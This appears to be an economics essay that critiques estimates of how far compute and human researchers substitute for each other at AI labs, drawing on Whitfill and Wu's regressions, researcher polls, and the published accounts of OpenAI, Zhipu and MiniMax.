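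If an AI lab set each team's internal price for a chip-hour at random, an economist would not need to measure research output. Each team would receive a budget to spend on chip-hours or on engineers from a shared pool, and the economist would only have to observe what it bought. Because the prices would be random, they would not vary systematically with teams' methods or talent. The lab would have to prevent teams from reselling cheap hours to one another and run the experiment long enough for them to change how they work.

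The result would still apply only to substitution within teams, so σ for the whole lab could be higher.

### Asking researchers

Surveys are much cheaper than experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland report two informal polls on how a large change in compute would affect research progress. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, probably toward the upper end. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that research would go 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute, and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 for researchers at leading labs, whose work they expected to depend more on compute.

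Answers like these can provide some evidence about σ if the survey covers both increases and decreases in compute. The table shows the change in research effort that the CES function predicts when compute and labor start with equal spending shares.

| σ | With a tenth of the compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 0.32 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 0.43 times | 4.3 times |

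Multiplying the two answers tests whether compute and researchers are complements or substitutes. When σ is 1, the product is exactly 1, because the gain from extra compute cancels the loss from having less. The product is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The test works for any spending shares, and even if doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

In the Slack poll, the product is 1.18 × 0.6, or 0.71, which points to complements. The CES function that fits both answers has a σ of about 0.63 and a compute share of about 12%. But the result is fragile, because σ would be 0.89 if the answer for ten times the compute had been 1.5 instead of 1.18. The six respondents also disagreed widely, with answers for a tenth of the compute ranging from 0.2 to 1.

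A single answer isn't enough to tell whether compute and researchers are complements. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 0.4 is consistent with a σ of 0.5 if compute makes up 17% of spending on the two, a σ of 1 if it makes up 40%, and a σ of 2 if it makes up 54%. A survey that asks only about having less compute therefore also needs data on the respondent's spending shares.

The question's wording matters because researchers might imagine either repeating their current experiments or choosing new ones. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI tools and asked how much more value the tools helped them create, instead of how much longer the same tasks would have taken without the tools. The answers can differ because AI tools change which tasks people choose to do. Similarly, with a tenth of the chips, a fixed list of experiments might take ten times as long, but a researcher who could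 choose different experiments would lose less. A question about the fixed list would exclude most of the substitution that σ is supposed to measure.

The answers also depend on how long people have had to adapt. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found that respondents worried more about talent and data than about access to compute, with few differences between academia and industry. One of the researchers behind the survey told AIhub, a website about AI research, that academics with little compute had already chosen fields and projects that needed less of it. Their lack of concern is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a leading lab that suddenly lost most of its chips. A good survey would ask about the effects in the first month after such a loss and two years after it.

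Other surveys have asked about extra labor. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of each employee, thinking 30 times as fast. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe answers to what appear to be the same questions. The respondents expected overall AI progress to become 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. But when they estimated the benefit of each mechanism separately, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, the products of their estimates averaged about 14. These answers can't support a precise σ because they are so inconsistent and because nobody has experienced a 900-fold increase in labor.

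A more promising approach would be to ask managers about trades they might actually make. Suppose a manager would give up one researcher for 100 chips today, but would want 250 if the team already had twice as many chips per researcher. Doubling compute per researcher then raises the value of a researcher in chips 2.5 times, so σ is ln(2)/ln(2.5), or about 0.76. The lab would not need to measure research output, and it could check the answers by offering some managers the trade.

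### How many observations are enough

The precision of an estimate from spending records depends on how much prices vary, how much S varies for other reasons, and the number of independent observations. In a regression of ln S on ln(w/r), the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value, is approximately

standard error of σ = residual spread ÷ (price spread × √n)

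The residual spread is the standard deviation of ln S around the fitted line, the price spread is the standard deviation of ln(w/r), and n is the number of independent observations.

Suppose the residual spread is 0.3, so that S is typically about 35% above or 26% below what prices predict. Suppose also that the price spread is 0.35. For a standard error of 0.15, the lab needs

n = (0.3 ÷ (0.35 × 0.15))² ≈ 33

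Even then, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.3 on each side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.7 would have an interval from 0.4 to 1.0, barely enough to distinguish complements from the Cobb-Douglas case. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 300 observations.

Five years of annual accounts from one lab would give a standard error of about 0.38 under the same assumptions. With so few observations, the residual spread is also uncertain, and allowing for this widens the 95% interval to about 1.2 on each side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.8 would be compatible with anything from −0.4 to 2.0. This calculation also assumes that the five years are independent, but a new research method could easily affect spending for several years in a row.

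Monthly records provide less information than the same number of independent observations, because one month usually resembles the next. If 90% of any deviation in prices carries over to the following month, and the same is true of the residuals, 36 months of data provide about as much information as four independent observations. One lab would need about 26 years of monthly data to match 33 independent observations.

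Adding teams helps, but less so if their residuals are correlated. Ten teams with unrelated residuals would turn those 36 months into the equivalent of about 38 independent observations, even if all ten faced the same prices. But teams in the same lab share software, managers and discoveries, which can affect all their residuals at once. If half the residual variance were common to all ten, they would provide the equivalent of only about seven observations.

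A lab could produce the necessary variation much faster by assigning internal prices to teams at random. If half the teams faced twice the price that the others did, the price spread would be 0.35, and 34 teams with unrelated residuals would be enough for a standard error of 0.15. With a fourfold price difference, about nine teams would be enough. Researchers might find the larger difference harder to accept, but few labs have 34 separate research teams that could take part.

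## The estimate from four AI labs, 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu had no access to internal records like these, so they pieced together prices and quantities for four labs from outside sources. Their data cover DeepMind (Google's AI lab) from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, from 2023, all up to 2024. Each observation is one lab in one year, and most come from DeepMind and OpenAI. The main regressions use 27 observations, although the years listed for the four labs add up to only 25.

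### Where the figures come from

| Variable | Source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research labor (L) | PitchBook's headcounts, roughly one a year | Researchers are a constant fraction of staff |
| Training compute (T) | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up for each year | A lab with no major release used as much as the year before |
| Research compute (K) | One third of T | OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024 holds for every lab and year |
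| Wage (w) | Financial statements where available, otherwise salary data | Salary is a constant 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute (r) | Epoch AI's cloud rental rates, divided by chip speed | Each lab rented the chips it was likely to be using that year |

The quality of the wage data varies. DeepMind's financial statements for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit, give total spending on staff, which Whitfill and Wu divided by headcount. For other labs and years, they estimated the salary of a mid-level research scientist from job postings, news reports and websites that collect pay data.

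The estimate bases the price of compute on how many operations a dollar bought from each lab's cloud provider, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. This required guessing which chips each lab used. OpenAI was assumed to use Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and the newer H100 in 2024.

The data on research compute are the weakest. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for other labs or earlier years, so they applied the same ratio to every lab and year.

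Most of these assumptions don't affect the estimate of σ if the proportion really is constant, because any error they introduce is then a constant proportional one. Proportions that changed over the decade can bias the estimate.

### Two regressions and two answers

The first regression measures compute in operations:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

Each lab has its own constant, which economists call a firm fixed effect, so the estimate uses only changes within a lab over time.

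The second regression measures compute in near-frontier experiments. A lab can run E = xK/T of them, where x is the number that allows for learning from smaller runs, and each one costs rT/x. Putting E in place of K and rT/x in place of r gives

ln(E/L) = constant + σ ln(wx/rT)

We can then substitute xK/T for E and move T and x to the right:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T

The constant now includes x. This regression differs from the first only in the extra term for training compute, and the coefficient on ln(w/r) is still σ.

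Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they measure compute in operations, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they measure it in near-frontier experiments. The first estimate implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. A negative σ is impossible, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that a lab must use in fixed proportions.

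The standard errors allow for errors at the same lab being correlated from year to year, but standard errors calculated this way tend to be too small when there are only four labs. When Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in their data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 for operations and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments. The 95% intervals are then about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. Neither includes 1, so random error in the data probably doesn't explain why the two versions disagree.

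### What the estimates mean for spending

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, restated both results in terms of research budgets. Compute got cheaper while wages stayed roughly constant. If compute and labor were complements, labs would have spent a growing fraction of their research budgets on labor, but they didn't. Near-frontier experiments got more expensive relative to wages, and labs spent a growing fraction on compute, as they would if experiments and labor were complements. Whitfill agreed that this drove the results.

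Both regressions are therefore ways to interpret the same fall in the researcher share. Suppose a lab spends equally on compute and researchers. If σ is 2.58 and the price of an operation halves, the lab will use six times as much compute per researcher. Its spending ratio (S) will rise to 3, and the researcher share will fall from 50% to 25%.

At a σ of −0.10, doubling the price of a near-frontier experiment raises S to about 2.1, and the researcher share falls to 32%. The lab would run 7% more experiments per researcher even though each experiment cost twice as much, which no cost-minimizing lab would do. At a σ of zero, it would run the same number per researcher, and the share would fall to 33%.

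Davidson also noticed that in these data, research compute per employee had not grown much since 2018, so the evidence that labs were spending heavily to relieve a shortage of experiments was weaker than he had expected.

### Robustness checks

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on parts of the data and with other methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version | Observations | σ with operations | σ with near-frontier experiments |
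|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Instrumental variable | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, with substitutes in one column and complements in the other. This is true of every row except the one with the adjusted compute price, where the estimate for operations falls below 1.

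The estimate using data from 2020 onward is also much less decisive than the main one. It is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with both Cobb-Douglas and moderate complements. Most of the evidence for strong substitution therefore depends on comparisons with the years before 2020, when the labs were smaller and did different research.

The model counts only human labor, so the estimates could be distorted if AI systems had already begun to do some of the research by 2024. Leaving out that year hardly changes them. The DeepMind version, which uses the best wage data, also gives similar results. But it follows a single lab through 11 years in which compute got steadily cheaper, so it can't separate the effect of prices from a steady drift in methods.

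The instrumental-variable version is meant to address that kind of problem. If new tools make researchers more productive, their pay may rise and each may also be able to use more compute. This would look like substitution in the regression, even though the higher pay did not cause the change. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the change in w/r predicted by local wages for skilled workers. They argue that these wages affect what a lab pays but not how a global AI company does research.

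Local wages predict w/r very well in the version with operations. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of the prediction, is 125, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. This is suspiciously high, because most of the rise in w/r came from cheaper compute, and wages in San Francisco or London don't make chips cheaper. The likely explanation is that wages rose steadily while the price of compute fell steadily, so the instrument mostly reflects the passage of time. When the regression also includes training compute, which has a strong trend of its own, the F-statistic falls to 9.9.

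### The estimate that fell below 1

The adjusted compute price appears to account for better algorithms. A reader had argued for counting effective compute, whose price had fallen faster than the rental data showed. Whitfill agreed and reran the regression, multiplying the ratio of wages to compute prices (w/r) by algorithmic efficiency (A), which he assumed doubled every eight months. The result was 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10, the same as in the paper's table. In the near-frontier version, A cancels out.

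The new estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so it can't distinguish complements from Cobb-Douglas. Even so, it would be a large change from 2.58, and neither unit of compute would then give good evidence for substitutes.

But the equation that Whitfill gives for this calculation adjusts the price of compute without adjusting the quantity. If research effort depends on effective compute, A × K, the cheapest mix satisfies

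ln(AK/L) = constant + σ ln(Aw/r)

His equation has ln(K/L) on the left. A lab whose algorithms become twice as efficient pays half as much for a unit of effective compute, but it also gets twice as many units from the same chips. Leaving out the second effect makes the lab seem to have barely responded to a large price cut.

The spending ratio, S, shows that something is wrong. A σ of 2.58 means that S rose as w/r rose, and S is the same in either unit. Accounting for algorithmic progress can therefore bring σ closer to 1 but not below it, as in the invented year.

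We can estimate the corrected figure by assuming that prices, compute per researcher and algorithmic efficiency all followed steady trends. The two published estimates are then consistent only if, each year, w/r rose about 73% and compute per researcher grew about 4.1-fold. With efficiency growing 2.8-fold a year, effective compute per researcher grew 11.7-fold a year and its price relative to researchers' wages fell 4.9-fold, so σ is ln(11.7)/ln(4.9), or 1.55. The same trends in w/r and compute per researcher can be used to calculate σ for other rates of algorithmic progress.

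| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | σ with only the price adjusted | σ with price and quantity adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Doubles every year | 1.14 | 1.70 |
| Doubles every eight months | 0.89 | 1.55 |
| Tenfold every year | 0.50 | 1.30 |

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared models of different dates and sizes. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) questions this method because the data don't capture all of a model's algorithmic quality, and labs may take the unmeasured part into account when choosing how much compute to use. Tenfold a year is the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues collect. At any of these rates, the fully adjusted σ stays above 1, so compute and researchers still appear to be substitutes in Whitfill and Wu's data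 when compute is measured as effective compute, though weaker ones than the headline figure suggests.

### What the one-third assumption does

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute has a much more serious effect on the near-frontier version. If K = T/3, then

E = xK/T = x/3

The near-frontier estimate treats every lab as able to run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI in 2024 therefore have identical values for one of the two inputs whose substitution the regression is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote and warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

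The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The left side, ln(K/L), becomes ln T − ln 3 − ln L, so the equation is

ln T − ln L = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T

Subtracting ln T from both sides and reversing the signs leaves

ln L = constant − σ ln(w/r) + σ ln T

The regression no longer includes research compute. It relates the number of people working at a lab to the lab's training compute and the relative price, w/r. An estimate of −0.10 means that, among years with equal training compute, a 1% higher w/r went with 0.1% more staff. This describes hiring and provides no independent information about experiments.

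If a lab keeps its staff constant but buys much more compute as compute gets cheaper, its σ in the first regression could be 2 or 3. In the second regression, T rises in exact proportion to K/L, so the T term explains all the change in K/L and the coefficient on w/r is zero. That would imply that compute and researchers are perfect complements at this lab, even though they are excellent substitutes.

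This undermines the main statistical argument for the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the version with operations were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on w/r, yet the coefficient fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The test would be useful with separate data on research compute. But when K is T divided by 3, adding T brings in the quantity being explained, and the coefficient would fall whichever version was right. The same problem partly explains why the near-frontier regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

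The case for complements doesn't depend entirely on this regression. If near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages at these labs while S rose, the two-date formula also implies that the inputs are complements when compute is measured in those experiments, provided the formula's other conditions hold. On the trends inferred above, it gives a σ of about 0.2 if staff grew 25% a year and about 0.3 if staff grew 50% a year. These values are possible, unlike −0.10, but they still assume the one-third ratio. The finding that the inputs are complements is more believable than the specific values of σ, but it requires that S did rise.

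### How much research compute the data miss

The data put research compute at one third of training compute, which was probably far too low for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Research compute would then have been nine times training compute, a ratio 27 times the one in the data. Cunningham and colleagues also report similar splits for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

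Another critic reached a similar conclusion by comparing costs. By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for research in 2023 and 2024, which would have cost about $30 million. OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The critic also wondered whether much of the $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on training had gone to experiments, since that sum would have paid for about 50 models of GPT-4's size.

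Wu answered this criticism, and Whitfill later wrote out the argument in full. Suppose the true amount of research compute is q times the recorded amount. Then

ln(K/L) = constant − ln q + σ ln(w/r)

where K is still the recorded amount. If q is the same every year, it only changes the constant. More generally, σ is unaffected as long as q is unrelated to w/r. Whitfill added that the gap should still make people less confident in the estimates, because it showed how little outsiders understood about the labs' spending.

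The algebra is right, but q almost certainly changed. Whitfill puts OpenAI's salaries in 2024 at $700 million, so the recorded $30 million of research compute was about 4% of the wage bill. On the trends inferred earlier, this ratio rose about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have spent about $400 on experiments for every $10 million in wages in 2016. Even at 1.9-fold a year, it would have spent only about $2,500. Neither figure is believable for a lab whose main work was training neural networks. OpenAI's published models were small in 2016, so a method that starts from published models misses nearly everything else it ran.

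The recorded figures therefore missed a larger proportion of research compute in 2016 than in 2024, so q fell as w/r rose. This made recorded compute per researcher grow faster than the true amount, and the estimate of 2.58 is too high as a result. If q fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in w/r, the true σ would be 1.58. If q fell a hundredfold, σ would be 0.58, and the inputs would be complements even with compute measured in operations.

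### Prices and staff

Other critics questioned whether the labs faced the prices in the data. One guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output by a factor of 1.5, while doubling its chips would raise it by a factor of only 1.18. With those returns, a cost-minimizing lab should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic put the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly one-ninth of that. This argument holds for any σ, because a cost-minimizing lab's last dollar should be equally productive in both uses.

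Whitfill replied that the best data, for OpenAI in 2024, gave a ratio of 0.7. That would reduce the discrepancy to a factor of about 3.5, which is still large but depends on the critic's guesses about returns. He accepted the broader point that costs may not be proportional to quantities. Labs that hire very quickly pay extra for onboarding and management, and labs that buy many chips may get a discount. If these extra costs and discounts changed over time, they would bias the estimate of σ. He suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the regression to allow for slow hiring, and said that data on Nvidia's bulk discounts would help account for chip costs.

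The same critic doubted that a single constant could describe a lab for the whole period. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic came with a computing partnership, so Anthropic may not have paid market prices for its chips. After ChatGPT, labs began to buy compute to earn revenue, and perhaps to stockpile it for automated research. Employees began to receive most of their pay in shares, which the critic thought were worth hundreds of times more than in 2017. Whitfill agreed that σ itself might have changed as the industry grew, which would be a problem for any forecast that uses a single value.

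The growth in equity pay suggests that wages rose faster than the data show. If the recorded w/r rose tenfold but total pay doubled relative to salary, the true rise would be twentyfold, and the estimate of 2.58 would fall to about 2. For price errors alone to bring it down to 1, the true rise would have to be about 380-fold. Errors in w and r are therefore unlikely to change the finding from substitutes to complements, but a drift in the unrecorded part of research compute easily could.

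Errors in headcount probably have the opposite effect, making the estimate of σ too low. As OpenAI and Anthropic built businesses, they hired salespeople and product staff, whom PitchBook counts along with researchers. If researchers fell from 80% to 40% of staff during a tenfold rise in w/r, compute per researcher grew by twice the factor the data show, and σ should be 0.3 higher.

The data also don't distinguish between kinds of labor. One reader suggested that faster or more capable researchers might replace compute even if a larger number of ordinary ones could not. Whitfill agreed that the model leaves this out. The spending record offers little evidence on the question, because labs have had little opportunity to hire people who think ten times as fast.

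### Later work by the same economists

Whitfill and Wu revised their paper in August 2025, and Whitfill posted the main dataset, so others can rerun the regression after adjusting both the price and the quantity of effective compute.

Neither result has become an accepted value for σ, even in the researchers' own later work. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, mention both findings in a footnote but use the Cobb-Douglas case as the baseline for their calculations. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much new software each produces. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help settle the choice of unit. Only a few organizations could extend such a test to the largest runs.

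In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues cited the 2025 paper as the existing evidence on substitution and called its findings inconclusive. Apart from data quality, the main weakness they identify is that nobody knows whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. They would prefer an experiment that gives teams random amounts of both labor and compute. Since human researchers are expensive, they suggest using AI labor.

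Their cheapest proposal is a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Comparing the product of the first two answers with the third would distinguish complements from substitutes, much as with the polls about having more or less compute. But the differences are small. For a lab with equal spending shares whose progress would double if it doubled both inputs, the product is 1.78 when σ is 0.5 and 2.12 when σ is 2. Managers would have to judge the effects to within a few percent, so the survey would need to include many managers or ask about changes much larger than a doubling.

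## A calculation from published company accounts

The two-date formula needs only the change in the spending ratio (S) and the change in the relative price (w/r). A few AI companies have disclosed enough about their spending to attempt the calculation, but none has disclosed the relative price.

OpenAI's budget for 2024 included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That makes S about 1.43 and compute's share 59%. Ho and Whitfill use these figures in their article on the software intelligence explosion, but raise the share to about 75% by counting only the pay of research staff, adding equity, and including a broader set of R&D costs. Adding equity alone would lower compute's share, so the other two changes must outweigh it.

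We can't infer σ from either figure, because a single year's split is compatible with any value of it. If OpenAI was minimizing its costs, the 59% share implies that 1% more research compute would have raised research effort by about 0.59% at that year's mix. To find σ, we would need to know what OpenAI would have bought at other prices. If compute had cost half as much, its share would have been 50% with a σ of 0.5, and 74% with a σ of 2.

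The figures for both dates have to be calculated using the same definitions. If an economist used the 59% figure for one year and calculated the next year's figure the way the 75% was calculated, S would appear to rise from 1.43 to 3 even if OpenAI had not changed its spending. If w/r had doubled in between, the formula would then give a σ of 2.1.

Ho and Whitfill also give growth rates that allow a rough calculation over time. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If pay per person stayed flat, S rose 57% a year. With the price of an operation falling 23% a year, σ is then 2.7, close to the 2.58 that Whitfill and Wu found for four labs. But if pay per person rose 30% a year, σ is only 1.4, and if it rose 57% a year, σ is 1. The compute figure also includes spending on serving customers, which probably grew quickly after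 ChatGPT's release, so even 1.4 may be too high.

### Two companies listed in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of large AI models, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both had to publish several years of accounts, which divide their research and development expenses into computing, staff and other costs.

MiniMax's figures are the more complete. Its computing line covers cloud services for training models, testing designs, running evaluations and building early prototypes, while the cost of answering customers' requests appears elsewhere in the accounts. MiniMax owns no training clusters, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!*, so an economist doesn't have to work out the cost of owned chips. The table gives R&D spending in millions of US dollars, with share-based pay included in staff costs.

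| Period | Computing | Staff | Other | S | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 2023 | 47.2 | 20.5 | 2.3 | 2.30 | 70% |
| 2024 | 140.6 | 45.1 | 3.2 | 3.12 | 76% |
| January–September 2024 | 103.1 | 33.2 | 2.3 | 3.10 | 76% |
| January–September 2025 | 142.4 | 34.9 | 3.0 | 4.08 | 80% |

The share in the last column leaves out other costs. MiniMax reports that its training costs fell from 530% of revenue to 267% between the two nine-month periods, and attributes this partly to more efficient training. But computing costs rose 38% while revenue nearly tripled, so the fall is not evidence that the company economized on compute.

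Secondary reports put computing at 17% of Zhipu's R&D expense in 2022 and 72% in the first half of 2025. Total R&D expense was 84.4 million yuan in 2022 and 1,595 million in the first half of 2025. *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026), a report by the brokerage GF Securities (广发证券), puts computing fees at 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, which matches the 72% share.

For 2022, the brokerage gives computing fees of 0.02 billion yuan, which could be 15 to 25 million yuan before rounding, or about 18% to 30% of R&D expense. The reported 17% is slightly too low to match, unless it was truncated from a figure just under 18%. The share clearly rose a lot, but its starting point is uncertain.

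### What the formula gives

If all of Zhipu's R&D spending other than computing fees went to labor, S rose from 0.20 to about 2.6. The formula then gives a σ of 4.7 if w/r doubled over the period and 2.8 if it quadrupled. The table compares these results with those for Zhipu at a higher starting share and for MiniMax from 2022 to the first nine months of 2025.

| Accounts | σ if w/r doubled | σ if w/r quadrupled |
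|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, starting from 17% | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Zhipu, starting from 30% | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax, everything but computing treated as labor | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax, actual staff costs | 3.4 | 2.2 |

If pay stayed flat and compute prices fell 23% a year for Chinese companies, as they did for American ones, we would expect w/r to roughly double. For w/r to have quadrupled, the price of a given amount of research labor would also have had to double.

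Using actual staff costs hardly changes the result for MiniMax, because its other costs are small. The correction could matter more for Zhipu, whose remaining R&D expense may include data services and depreciation on computing equipment. But the public totals don't show how much of that remainder was research pay, so the same correction isn't possible for Zhipu.

Taken at face value, all these estimates imply that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. At a σ of 4.7, a company would use 26 times as much compute per researcher if the price of compute halved. It is hard to believe that any lab would respond this strongly, and MiniMax's accounts point to a possible source of the high estimates. The next table applies the formula to shorter periods.

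| Period | σ if w/r rose 30% | σ if w/r rose 60% | σ if w/r doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| First nine months, 2024 to 2025 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Two-thirds of the rise in ln S happened between 2022 and 2023, when MiniMax's computing bill grew more than elevenfold. A company that is just starting to train large models has to hire people before it has much for them to run, so its first large purchase of compute mostly reflects the start of a new kind of work rather than a response to lower prices. Leaving out 2022 lowers the estimate to about 2 if w/r rose 30% a year. The estimates from the two later periods also agree, although their data overlap a little because both include most of 2024.

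Zhipu's accounts begin at a similarly early stage. Its annualized R&D spending rose about 38-fold between 2022 and the first half of 2025, or a little over five doublings. Growth alone would explain the whole rise in S if each doubling of the research program raised S by 62% at constant prices. An effect that large would be surprising in an established lab, but much less so in a company that spent only about 20 million yuan on computing in its first reported year.

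This objection applies less to MiniMax's most recent figures, so they are the most likely place in these accounts to find evidence of substitution. Between the two nine-month periods, its total R&D expense grew by only 30%, while S rose by 32%. For growth alone to explain that rise, S would have to double every time the program doubled in size.

### Training runs and experiments in one line

Each company's computing figure combines research experiments with final training runs. If final runs made up a growing share of the total, the estimates of σ are too high.

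Suppose final runs took 10% of MiniMax's training compute in the first nine months of 2024, the share Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI. Final runs would have had to take 32% a year later to bring σ down to 1. Training a large new model could raise the share that much in a year, so the most recent comparison doesn't rule out that compute and researchers are complements. For Zhipu, experiments would have had to shrink from 90% of training compute to 7% to explain the whole change since 2022. Final runs may have contributed to Zhipu's estimate of 4.7 but are unlikely to account for most of it.

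MiniMax also moves computing resources between training and serving customers as demand changes. This saves money, but the split between research and sales costs then depends partly on how the company allocates a shared bill. The company also uses AI agents for software development and routine tasks. Its R&D breakdown has no separate line for them, so its training costs may include some automated labor.

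The accounts provide even less information about near-frontier experiments, because they don't give the size of the largest run. Suppose MiniMax's largest run grew in proportion to its total training compute. The cost of a near-frontier experiment would then have risen 38% between the two nine-month periods, the same as the computing bill. If pay was also flat, σ would be 0.15. But this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, as in the four-lab study, so the low σ is no better supported than the high one.

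### Leased chips and share-based pay

Zhipu has changed how it obtains compute, which moves costs from one line of its accounts to another. ChinaTalk found that some of Zhipu's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 were from sellers of computing hardware, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Zhipu's legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports that in 2024 the company mainly leased computing equipment, which it recorded as capital expenditure, and in 2025 it mainly bought computing as a service. Capital expenditure fell 84% between those years, from 462 million yuan to 75 million.

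A made-up example shows how much such a switch can distort the estimate. Suppose a company spends 300 million yuan on computing services and 100 million on staff, and records another 100 million in depreciation on leased chips. If an economist treats everything except computing services as labor, S is 1.5. The next year the company replaces the leased chips with services at the same cost. S now appears to be 4, although the company has the same chips and people. If w/r rose 30% that year, the switch alone would raise the estimate of σ by 3.7.

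Share-based pay also complicates the estimate of σ. Zhipu's expense for it rose from 24 million yuan in 2024 to 558 million in 2025, when it made up 41% of all pay at the company. The estimate depends on whether the increase was a higher price for the same labor, payment for more or better labor, or a cost that had little to do with that year's research.

The first half of 2025, when Zhipu recorded 159 million yuan of share-based pay, gives a sense of the range. Suppose all of that pay went to researchers, the rest of the non-computing R&D expense was also labor, and w/r doubled before counting any equity.

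| Treatment of share-based pay | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Left out of labor costs | 5.3 |
| Counted as payment for more or better labor | 4.7 |
| Counted as a higher price for the same labor | 3.2 |

The accounting expense is a poor guide to which treatment is right. MiniMax, for instance, values options on the day it grants them, spreads the cost over the period employees must stay, and adjusts the expense if fewer options are likely to vest. Its share-based R&D expense was $4.72 million for the first nine months of 2024 but $4.70 million for the full year, so the charge for the last quarter was slightly negative even though its researchers were still working.

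### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhipu's later results give total R&D expense but not how it was split between staff and computing. The total rose 45% to 3,180 million yuan in 2025, and Knowledge Atlas Technology attributes the increase to both. Total pay across the company was 1,363 million yuan, so even if all of it had gone to researchers, 57% of R&D expense would have been for something other than pay.

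The true figure must be higher, since the company also employs salespeople and administrators, but it is hard to say by how much. Non-staff R&D spending was 2.9 times research pay if researchers received 60% of total pay, and 1.9 times if they received 80%. The ratio for the first half of 2025 was about 2.6, so whether it rose or fell depends on a guess about researchers' share of pay.

Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters that Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on R&D in the first half of 2026, a rise of 36.6%. That growth rate implies about 1.54 billion yuan a year earlier, slightly below the 1.59 billion the company had originally reported. Rounding explains only part of the gap. If Zhipu has since moved some costs out of R&D, an economist would have to restate the earlier figures before comparing them with the new ones.

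The price of compute also became harder to infer in 2026. Knowledge Atlas Technology describes a shortage of computing power since February and reports that it raised the price of access to its models by 83% from the end of 2025. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that strong demand and limited capacity led MiniMax to raise its prices too. These are not prices for research compute, but they suggest that an extra chip-hour was worth more to both companies than before, and perhaps more than they paid for it. A split of R&D spending for 2026 would therefore reflect rationing as well as substitution.

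### The most useful missing line

The most useful addition to these accounts would be the number of chip-hours covered by the computing bill, by type of chip, because an economist could then work out the price each company paid. Without it, the economist has to estimate the price change from data on other companies in other countries.

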